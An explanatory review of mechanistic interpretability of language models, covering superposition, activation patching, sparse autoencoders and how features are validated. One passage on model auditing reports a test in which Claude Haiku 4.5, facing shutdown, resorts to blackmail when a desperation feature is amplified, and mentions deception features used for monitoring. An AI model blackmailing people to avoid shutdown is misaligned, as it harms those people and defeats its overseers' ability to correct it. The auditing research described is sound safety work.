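# Mechanistic interpretability of large language models: from features to circuits, and what stands in the way of full understanding

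## What would it mean to understand a language model from the inside?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network by identifying the parts it computes with and how those parts interact. They compare the work to reverse engineering, in which a programmer works out what a finished program does without seeing its source code. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, states the goal in its most ambitious form, as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, which is an outline of a program in near-ordinary language.

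The work is necessary because nobody writes the procedures that a language model follows. Engineers choose the model's layout and training method, and training then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei repeats a remark by Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field and fellow founder of the AI company Anthropic, that such systems are grown more than they are built.

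### From a token to a prediction

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The large language models discussed here are transformers, which consist mainly of a stack of similar layers. For example, a competent model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To see how, we can follow the last token, "in", through the model.

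The model begins by swapping the token for its embedding, a fixed list of numbers that training has assigned to it. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

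h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the stream after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads add and f(l) is what its MLP layer adds. The stream at any depth is therefore just the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers pass their results to one another through it.

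Attention heads move information between positions. The embedding of "in" contains nothing about Rome or monuments, so heads have to bring that information from the position of "Colosseum". A head scores the current position and all earlier ones, takes more information from those with higher scores, and adds a transformed version of it to the stream at the current position. One computation determines where a head takes information from and another determines what it takes, and researchers can study them separately.

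The MLP layer processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, applies a simple non-linear function (the simplest version, ReLU, sets negative values to zero) and adds the result back to the stream, scaled by a second set of weights. The neurons' outputs and the stream's contents are called activations. These numbers depend on the input, whereas the weights stay the same from prompt to prompt.

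After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at "in" by one more table of weights, the unembedding, to produce a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues show how much depends on the layers between the embedding and the unembedding by removing them all. A transformer with no layers can only learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack", so it cannot use "Colosseum" to predict what comes after "in".

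### Why the weights are not enough

Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate every number in this process exactly. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that this does little to help us understand the model. They observed that researchers had complete descriptions of image classifiers and Go-playing networks but still could not say how a classifier tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights.

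Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go. They suspect that networks with broad abilities resemble Go, because most of what such a network has learned is detail about a complicated world, which can't be compressed. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether people will one day understand trained networks, whether only minds better than human ones could, or whether it is impossible.

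Olah is more hopeful in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, which compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the program's memory. A reader can't understand a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, or a weight without knowing what the activations at both ends of it represent. Compiled operating systems are also enormous, and engineers eventually make sense of them by dividing memory into variables and working out what each one means. This answers part of the compactness worry, since a very long description can still be intelligible piece by piece. It does not show that a network's activations divide into such pieces, or that there are few enough of them for anyone to get through.

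Researchers who can inspect every weight of a network may still need to find the right variables before they can understand it, as studies of very small networks trained on arithmetic show. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. They recovered the whole algorithm, in which the network turns numbers into rotations about a circle and combines the rotations with trigonometric identities. The same analysis did not work well on networks that had learned modular multiplication. Their internals looked like a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a different and less readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this density to the analysis, which had used the mathematical transform suited to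 addition. The transform suited to multiplication gives a sparse description and shows that the network uses logarithms to convert multiplication into addition.

### Features, circuits and superposition

The terms for those variables and their connections, features and circuits, come from work on vision. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent years studying InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In *Zoom In* (2020), they proposed that its basic units are features. A feature is a property that the network represents, and they took each one to correspond to a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. In the easiest cases, the combination is a single neuron. For example, some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves at a particular orientation, an interpretation the team supported with seven kinds of evidence. In one test, they set the weights of a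 curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of it, and the result behaved much like the original.

The same paper defines a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. For example, one neuron detects cars by combining wheels in the lower part of its field of view with windows in the upper part. Researchers who study language models use the word more loosely, for any set of components or features whose connections together produce a behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers built only from attention layers. Given "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", the model predicts "urs". One attention head records at the position of "urs" that the previous token was "D". At the final "D", a head in a later layer finds that position and raises the probability of "urs". The circuit appears only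 in models with at least two attention layers, because the second head depends on the output of the first.

There is no settled definition of a feature. If any function of the input qualifies, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", which Olah finds unsatisfying. If a feature must be something people can put into words, the definition excludes anything a network represents for which people have no concept. Olah leans towards defining features as the "independent units" into which a representation decomposes, but admits that this is vague, which matters when counting features.

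Neurons would be convenient units of analysis, but many are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron in a small language model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons also make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them covers twenty-five possible relations between meanings.

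The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Olah and colleagues saw a hint of this in their car detector. The next layer spread the car feature over neurons that mostly detected dogs, instead of giving it a neuron of its own. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so the overlap does little harm.

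*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) produced superposition under controlled conditions. Its toy network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then approximately reconstructs the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W is a table of learned weights and b is a learned offset. In one experiment, the network had to compress five features into two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, it stored more than two, but they interfered with one another.

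The geometry shows why it matters that features are rarely active. Suppose five directions of equal length point to the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. A feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and at −0.81 on the two directions further away. ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31. When both neighbours of an inactive feature are active at once, which seldom happens if features are sparse, their contributions add up to 0.62 and the network registers a feature that is not there.

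The experiment proves that networks can work this way. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the toy results apply to real networks, and polysemantic neurons are not conclusive evidence of superposition, since they can arise without it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Imagine one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally likely contexts that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model's average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though there is no superposition. Some researchers have since argued that the field misread its early evidence for superposition.

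### Testing an explanation from the inside

Suppose a researcher notices that some activation is high whenever a prompt mentions a landmark. That is a correlation, and the model might not use the activation. The basic causal test is to change the activation while the model runs and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

The crudest version is ablation, which means setting an activation to zero or to its average value. But activations carry many kinds of information at once. In "The Colosseum is in", they reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and losing any of this information may make the answer wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) therefore recommend a more targeted procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then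 runs "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. Both prompts are English and ask for a location, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" suggests that the activation helps process the landmark. Repeating the swap across layers and positions maps where the information travels.

The direction of the swap determines what the result means. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activation is necessary. The two tests can disagree, because when the behaviour needs two components, restoring only one has no effect even though both matter. Disrupting a component can also have no effect if another component is enough to produce the behaviour. Backup heads in real models provide this kind of redundancy, taking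 over when a researcher disables the head that normally does a job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled head looked much less important than it was.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, uses the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum in the same way and concludes that, if the output does not change, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The case of two jointly necessary components shows that this conclusion does not always follow. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies what patching one site at a time misses. Within the family of cubic hypotheses that it analyses, and with affine (straight-line) connections, the method cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions for two sites and 71.4% for five. A patching result is also evidence only about the kind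 of prompts that the researcher tried.

### An early dictionary of features for a language model

In late 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic brought together the ideas of feature, superposition and causal test in one study. They applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned features, to a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. This produced a dictionary of 4,096 features. The team acknowledged that other researchers had already used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in transformers with several layers.

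One of these features responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron matched the feature. When the team switched it off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held it at its highest observed value while the model was continuing a plain count from 1 to 10, the output changed to Arabic script. These two experiments are much stronger evidence of what the feature does than a list of texts on which it is active, though the team chose this feature, and a few others like it, because they were easy to check.

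The evidence for the dictionary as a whole was thinner but still favourable. One author rated how interpretable neurons and features were without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The team also replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, which preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction. A dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading these percentages as the share of the model they understood, because some features may have no clear meaning and each further gain is likely to need many more features than the last.

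### Four grades of understanding

That warning reflects an ambiguity in the word "understand", which researchers have used for at least four achievements that require very different evidence. Claims about language models since 2024 need to be judged against all four.

The most modest kind of understanding is *naming the parts*, which means listing a model's features or components and saying what each responds to and, ideally, how it affects the output. The Arabic-script feature is a well-supported entry in such a list. Even a long, accurate list can leave open how the parts combine to produce an answer.

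*Explaining one answer* means showing which parts of the model led it to answer "Rome" on one prompt, and by what steps. Interventions on that prompt can support or refute the explanation. The explanation may still fail on another prompt, because the model may reach "Paris" for the Louvre by a different route.

*Explaining a behaviour across inputs* requires a mechanism that holds over a stated range of prompts, including new ones. The induction circuit is meant to be such a mechanism for repeated text. To confirm that a mechanism holds this broadly, Heimersheim and Nanda advise varying the prompts widely, disrupting everything outside the proposed circuit and checking that the behaviour survives. Extending an explanation of a single answer this far is difficult. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, argue that when features overlap, the weights between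 them pick up spurious connections, which are part of the arithmetic but serve no purpose. An explanation of one prompt can largely avoid these connections, but an analysis meant to hold for the model in general has to separate them from the ones that matter. Olah, Turner and Conerly think this may be the fundamental bottleneck.

*Accounting for the whole model*, or full understanding, means explaining all its important mechanisms well enough to predict what it will do on new inputs. Nanda and colleagues' explanation of their modular-addition networks meets this standard, but those networks perform a single task with a known correct answer. In 2023, researchers were a long way from understanding language models this well. Bricken and colleagues described a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer as, in some sense, the simplest language model that they "profoundly don't understand". By comparison,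 GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

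## How are features found, and how many have been mapped?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find most of the features they study in large language models. Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a one-layer transformer in 2023, which left open whether it would work on a model that people use. In 2024, teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained dictionaries with up to tens of millions of entries on much larger models and found many interpretable features. What an entry represents depends on how the dictionary is trained.

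### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer network that researchers train on a language model's activations, without changing the language model's weights. To collect the training data, they run the language model over a large body of text and record its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer.

The autoencoder takes in one activation x, the list of numbers at a single token position. Its first layer, the encoder, has one unit for each feature in the dictionary. Each unit multiplies x by its own list of weights, adds an offset and applies ReLU:

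f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

The result, f_i, is the strength of feature i on that token. The second layer, the decoder, holds a direction d_i for each feature. It rebuilds the activation by adding up these directions in proportion to their strengths:

x′ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F

Here c is a learned offset and F is the number of features, which is much larger than the number of entries in x. A feature's direction normally means its d_i.

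Training adjusts the weights of both layers to make a loss as small as possible. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use a loss that comes to the following when every direction has length 1:

loss = |x − x′|² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_F)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, so Templeton and colleagues multiply each strength by the length of its direction before summing.

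A small example shows why the penalty is needed. Take an activation space with only two numbers and a dictionary of three directions, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The code (2, 0, 0), meaning two units of the first direction and none of the others, exactly rebuilds the activation (2, 0). So does (3, 1, 1), because three units of the first direction give (3, 0) and one unit of each of the others adds (−1, 0). The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths never changes the result, and infinitely many codes have the same reconstruction error. A penalty of 0.1 per unit adds 0.2 to the loss for (2, 0, 0) and 0.5 for (3, 1, 1), so training favours the sparse code.

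The encoder can compute this answer in one step, without a search. If each unit's weights are its feature's direction, with no offset, the three sums are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, giving (2, 0, 0).

This only shows which code has the lowest loss. Researchers assume that this code is also close to what the language model represents. The superposition hypothesis makes the assumption plausible because it holds that each feature is rarely active, but minimizing the loss does not guarantee that it is true.

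### What TopK and JumpReLU fix

The penalty in this loss grows with the strength of the active features as well as their number, so training can reduce the loss a little by setting each strength slightly too low. In the example, the code (1.95, 0, 0) has a squared error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.195, for a total of 0.1975, which is lower than the exact answer's 0.2. Researchers call this bias shrinkage, and it gets worse as λ rises.

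Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty. Their TopK encoder computes its sums as before, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. This guarantees sparsity, so the loss can be the squared error alone. Researchers can also set the number of active features directly by choosing k, instead of tuning λ by trial and error.

Gao and colleagues tested whether shrinkage was real by taking trained autoencoders, freezing the choice of active features and recalculating the strengths that would give the best reconstruction. The strengths tended to rise in the ReLU version, as expected if training had set them too low, but not in the TopK version. The correction closed only part of the gap in quality between the two, so shrinkage was not the only problem with the older ReLU design.

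A drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly k features, however simple or complicated the text is at that point. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, let the number vary by giving each feature its own threshold. Their JumpReLU function sets a sum to zero if it is below the threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

In the pentagon of overlapping features described earlier, an ordinary ReLU encoder can remove the false activation of 0.31 on neighbouring features with an offset of −0.31, but the same offset lowers the true activation from 1 to 0.69. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.31 and leaves the 1 unchanged.

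Rajamanoharan and colleagues also changed the penalty to depend only on the number of active features, not their strengths. At 0.1 per feature, the penalty is 0.1 for (2, 0, 0) and 0.3 for (3, 1, 1), and lowering the 2 to 1.95 no longer reduces it. But a count changes in steps, and a small change to a threshold usually has no effect on a given activation, so the standard training method has no slope to follow. The team therefore used the activations close to a threshold to estimate the average effect of moving it.

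On Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about nine billion weights, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more accurately than an earlier design called Gated, and as well as TopK or slightly better, at the same number of active features. The features from all three designs scored about equally for interpretability in human ratings and automated tests. More accurate reconstruction does not necessarily mean a better explanation. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible activation its own entry, but it would explain nothing.

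### The large dictionaries

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They read the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because this took less compute than reading an MLP layer and partly because they expected abstract features there. OpenAI published its dictionary for GPT-4 in June.

Both models were proprietary, which made it hard for outsiders to build on the work. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) described more than 400 autoencoders that Google DeepMind had trained and made available for anyone to download. They cover every layer of two Gemma 2 models and three layers of a larger one. Each layer of the two smaller models has separate autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The project used more than a fifth as much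 computing power as training GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a successor for the Gemma 3 models, came out in December 2025. It covers every layer of five models with up to 27 billion weights, and adds versions tuned on chat data. Its dictionaries use JumpReLU, with a penalty that steers the average number of active features towards a chosen target. They also nest a smaller dictionary inside the larger one, which Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page calls Matryoshka training, after the Russian dolls. The nesting encourages the smaller dictionary to hold general concepts and leaves the details to the rest.

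| Dictionaries | Language model | Features | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 on average |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million in the largest | the same number on every token (TopK) |
| Lieberum and colleagues, August 2024 | Gemma 2, all layers of the 2B and 9B models, three of the 27B | 16,000 to 1 million each, over 30 million in total | varies by version, about 50 in one series |
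| McDougall and colleagues, December 2025 | Gemma 3, all layers of five models from 270M to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million each | targets from 10 to 150 |

The dictionary sizes in the table overstate the number of working features, because some entries never become active. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was inactive on all of 10 million tokens. By that measure, about 2% of their smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which leaves roughly 12 million working features out of 34 million in the largest. That dictionary had about eight times as many entries as the middle one, which had 4 million, but only about four times as many working features.

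Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead features in some of their tests. To reduce this, they started the encoder and decoder with matching directions and added a small term to the loss that trains dead features to account for the error left by the live ones. Only 7% of the 16 million features in their dictionary ended up dead, which left about 15 million working features, more than in Anthropic's largest dictionary.

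Reconstruction quality is harder to compare because the teams measured it differently. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. OpenAI's team replaced the real activation in GPT-4 with its reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. It did about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

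The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage done by the imperfect reconstruction with the damage done by setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the whole residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison, as Gao and colleagues note. The 10% figure gives a better idea of how much was lost. High percentages for a dictionary of the residual stream deserve some suspicion unless the baseline is clear.

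In the Gemma models, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction errors in the residual stream hurt prediction more than proportionally similar errors in the output of one MLP or attention layer. They suggest this is because a single layer adds only a small part of what the stream carries. Their dictionaries did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament texts, probably because most of the training text was in English.

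Researchers have mapped features numbering in the low tens of millions for a single layer of a single model. Adding up the published totals would be misleading. Gemma Scope's 30 million features include many near-duplicates, because neighbouring layers share much of their content and several dictionaries of different sizes cover the same layer. More importantly, researchers choose a dictionary's size before training it, so the figure of 34 million reflects Anthropic's budget rather than the number of features Claude 3 Sonnet represents. Larger dictionaries repeatedly included features missing from smaller ones.

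Most of these entries have also been mapped only in a loose sense. Each has a direction and a record of the texts on which it is active, but people have looked closely at only a tiny fraction. Templeton and colleagues listed exploring millions of features as an open problem.

### How researchers check a feature

To interpret a feature, researchers usually start by listing the texts on which it is most active. For one of the 34 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, almost all of these texts mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Such a list can be misleading because it omits the many texts on which the feature is only weakly active. Templeton and colleagues therefore took about 1,000 examples across all levels of activation and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each matched the feature's description, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match.

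When the feature was strongly active, the text was about the bridge. When it was weakly active, the text was often about other bridges or other sights in San Francisco. This might mean that activation strength represents how closely something fits the concept, or that the autoencoder failed to separate neighbouring features, and the ratings are consistent with both explanations.

They also don't show whether the feature becomes active every time the bridge comes up. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about a concept. As a basic check, they gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. In every language, this feature was the most active on average. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained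 only on text.

Researchers test whether a feature affects what the model does by steering with it. They change the feature's strength while the model runs, in effect adding or subtracting some of its direction in the residual stream, and let the later layers run on the result. When researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to claim that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

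This is good evidence that the feature's name is accurate. The team had chosen the name from the texts that activated the feature, and it correctly predicted what would happen in a conversation where the feature would normally have been inactive. But ten times the normal maximum is far above any activation the model would produce by itself. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can push the model towards the bridge, but not how much the model relies on that direction when it answers an ordinary question about San Francisco.

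The researchers tested a feature for errors in computer code more rigorously, because code is either right or wrong. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs. When the researchers set it to three times its maximum on a correct program, the model predicted an error message for an error that did not exist. When they set it far below zero on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the fault. The label "typo" would not have predicted either result. The researchers suspected that many other features represent other kinds of code error.

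Another feature was active on functions that add numbers, even those that add only by calling another function. Increasing its activation while the model processed a function that multiplies led the model to output 3 for the inputs 1 and 2, and to describe the function as returning their sum.

Templeton and colleagues picked these examples because they were clear. To see how typical they were, the team compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and Claude 3 Opus explained the features significantly better. Most of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary also did not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. OpenAI's team found that many features in its own dictionary, especially in GPT-4, still responded to a mixture of things when it looked at random examples instead of the strongest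 ones.

Later work has made the limits of the text-based check clearer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes two features that both seem to mean "green", taken from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The texts that activate them look much the same, and both are active when someone asks Claude for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing the other doesn't affect that answer, but it changes green to blue when Claude is asked for the numerical code for green on a web page.

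The same researchers collected ten groups of similar-looking features in which only one feature per group affected a given answer, and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to identify that feature. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only the activating texts, barely better than chance. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw which tokens each feature promotes and which later features it influences. The groups were deliberately hard and there were only ten, but the result suggests that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is convincing mainly because it also passed the steering test.

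### What dictionaries are for in 2026

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are old models, and their dictionaries are now mostly of historical interest. A dictionary describes the model it was built for and perhaps its close relatives, but it doesn't carry over to a new generation of models. Lieberum and colleagues found, for instance, that dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 also worked well on the version tuned for conversation.

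What has lasted is the use of dictionaries as an instrument for other questions. Training one is expensive, so researchers outside the large companies generally start from a ready-made set:

- *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses existing autoencoders for every layer of a GPT-2, a Gemma and a Llama model, and subtracts selected features from the residual stream to see what the model does without them.
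- *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) intervenes with feature directions to study how models represent negation in different languages.
- *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) looks at unfamiliar input. As the share of misspelled words in a text rises, more and more concepts become active in GPT-2 that the clean text does not activate.
- *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) draws on Gemma Scope 2 to study what further training changes inside a model.

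According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team has also lowered the priority of basic research on tools like sparse autoencoders. McDougall and colleagues write that they are less interested in new autoencoder designs than in real tasks such as debugging strange behaviour.

Anthropic researchers use dictionaries to audit models. They look for conversations in which a model behaves worryingly, see which features are active and use those features to monitor other conversations or trace how the behaviour arises. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 plays an assistant that learns it will be shut down and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Anthropic found several features related to desperation. Raising one of them made the model resort to blackmail, but raising the others did not, even though at least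 one looked very similar. This helps researchers decide which feature to monitor, but a feature that can cause blackmail when researchers raise it may play no part in an ordinary conversation. Templeton and colleagues gave a related warning about features for deception in 2024, because a model can represent lying without doing it.

The main practical problem is the number of features. An autoencoder with 128 active features per token produces about 45,000 activations for a 351-token reply, and many of them concern punctuation, syntax or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 presents one remedy, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes it in full. The researchers average the residual stream over all tokens in a turn (one user message or one assistant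 reply) and train an otherwise ordinary autoencoder on the averages. The 351-token reply then has about 128 active features in total. Details that change from word to word mostly cancel out in the average, while a topic or tone that runs through the whole reply remains.

Der and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a dictionary of 32,768 features. In one example, the assistant wrongly says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The ordinary features that stood out were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged ones included a feature for wrong answers to this kind of puzzle, which is what an auditor would want to know. Der and colleagues chose the example by hand because it showed the contrast well.

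Der and colleagues also ran a broader comparison, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often reveal specific words. Averaging loses this kind of detail. When the researchers used the turn-averaged dictionary to reconstruct single tokens, its error was larger than if it had returned all zeros.

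A nested version avoids most of this loss. Half of its features have to reconstruct the average of the turn, and all of them together have to reconstruct each token. It came close to the specialised dictionaries on both, with a relative error of 0.116 on averages (against 0.097) and 0.167 on single tokens (against 0.162).

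## Do the mapped features capture what the model represents?

The Golden Gate Bridge and code-error features passed demanding tests, but researchers picked them because they were clear. It is harder to tell whether a whole dictionary matches what its model represents, because nobody has the correct list to compare it with. Since 2024, researchers have checked indirectly by examining what dictionaries leave out, comparing them with one another and with simpler tools, and fitting them to untrained networks. Most of the results were unfavourable, but several count more against sparse autoencoders than against the idea that models represent features as directions.

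### What reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary never rebuilds an activation exactly. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error fell as their dictionaries grew, but the curve that fitted it best levelled off above zero. This gives reason to doubt that the error consists only of features the dictionaries were too small to include, since larger dictionaries would eventually remove that kind of error.

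Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error can be predicted from the activation by linear regression, which uses only weighted sums of the activation's entries. They used published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and recorded about 247,000 activations. The regression predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary.

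The unpredictable remainder, which they call nonlinear error, shrank much less. In the middle layers, at a fixed level of sparsity, it stayed about the same size while the dictionaries grew many times larger, so nearly all the improvement came from the predictable, linear part. Engels and colleagues also trained a new autoencoder on each part, using a dictionary where the two were about equally large. The new autoencoders left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54% for the linear part, and the features from the nonlinear part were slightly less interpretable. The difference is modest, but it fits their view that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features.

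Both parts damage the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. How bad the damage looks depends on the baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small dictionary for GPT-2 preserves 91.5% of a layer's contribution to prediction if the baseline is setting the activations to zero, but 87.6% if it is replacing them with their average. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing with a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

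The nonlinear error may come from the autoencoder rather than the model. The encoder is a likely source, because it picks the active features in one step instead of searching for the best combination. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the dictionary's directions fixed and running such a search. It reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The dictionary may have the wrong directions, or the activations may contain structure that no sum of a few directions can express. These are the two main remaining explanations, and the experiments do not separate them.

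### Features that split and features with holes

As a dictionary grows, a broad feature often divides into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues saw a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, become three features in a larger dictionary, one of them for digits. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate Gemma 2 features for tokens starting with "L" and tokens starting with "l". Such splitting does little harm as long as a researcher can find all the narrower features.

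Chanin and colleagues also described a worse problem, feature absorption. One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B is active on tokens that start with S, so anyone who read a list of those tokens would label it "starts with S". Yet it is inactive on "short", a word the model can spell. A feature for variants of "short" is active instead, and its direction contains a small component of "starts with S". This feature is about five times as strong on "short" as the general feature is on other S-words, so it supplies about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general feature would.

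Switching off the "short" feature badly damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using first-letter information even though the feature that seemed to represent it was inactive.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose every S-word adds a direction s to the activation, and "short" also adds a direction t, so its activation is s + t. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles. A dictionary with one feature for s and one for t needs both at strength 1, which gives a total penalty of 0.2 if the penalty is 0.1 per unit of strength. If the second feature instead points halfway between s and t, it can reconstruct s + t by itself at strength 1.41, with a penalty of 0.141. The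 penalty for other S-words stays the same. Training therefore favours the dictionary whose "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on "short". If the penalty instead depends on the number of active features, as in JumpReLU, the reduction is even larger, from 0.2 to 0.1 at 0.1 per feature.

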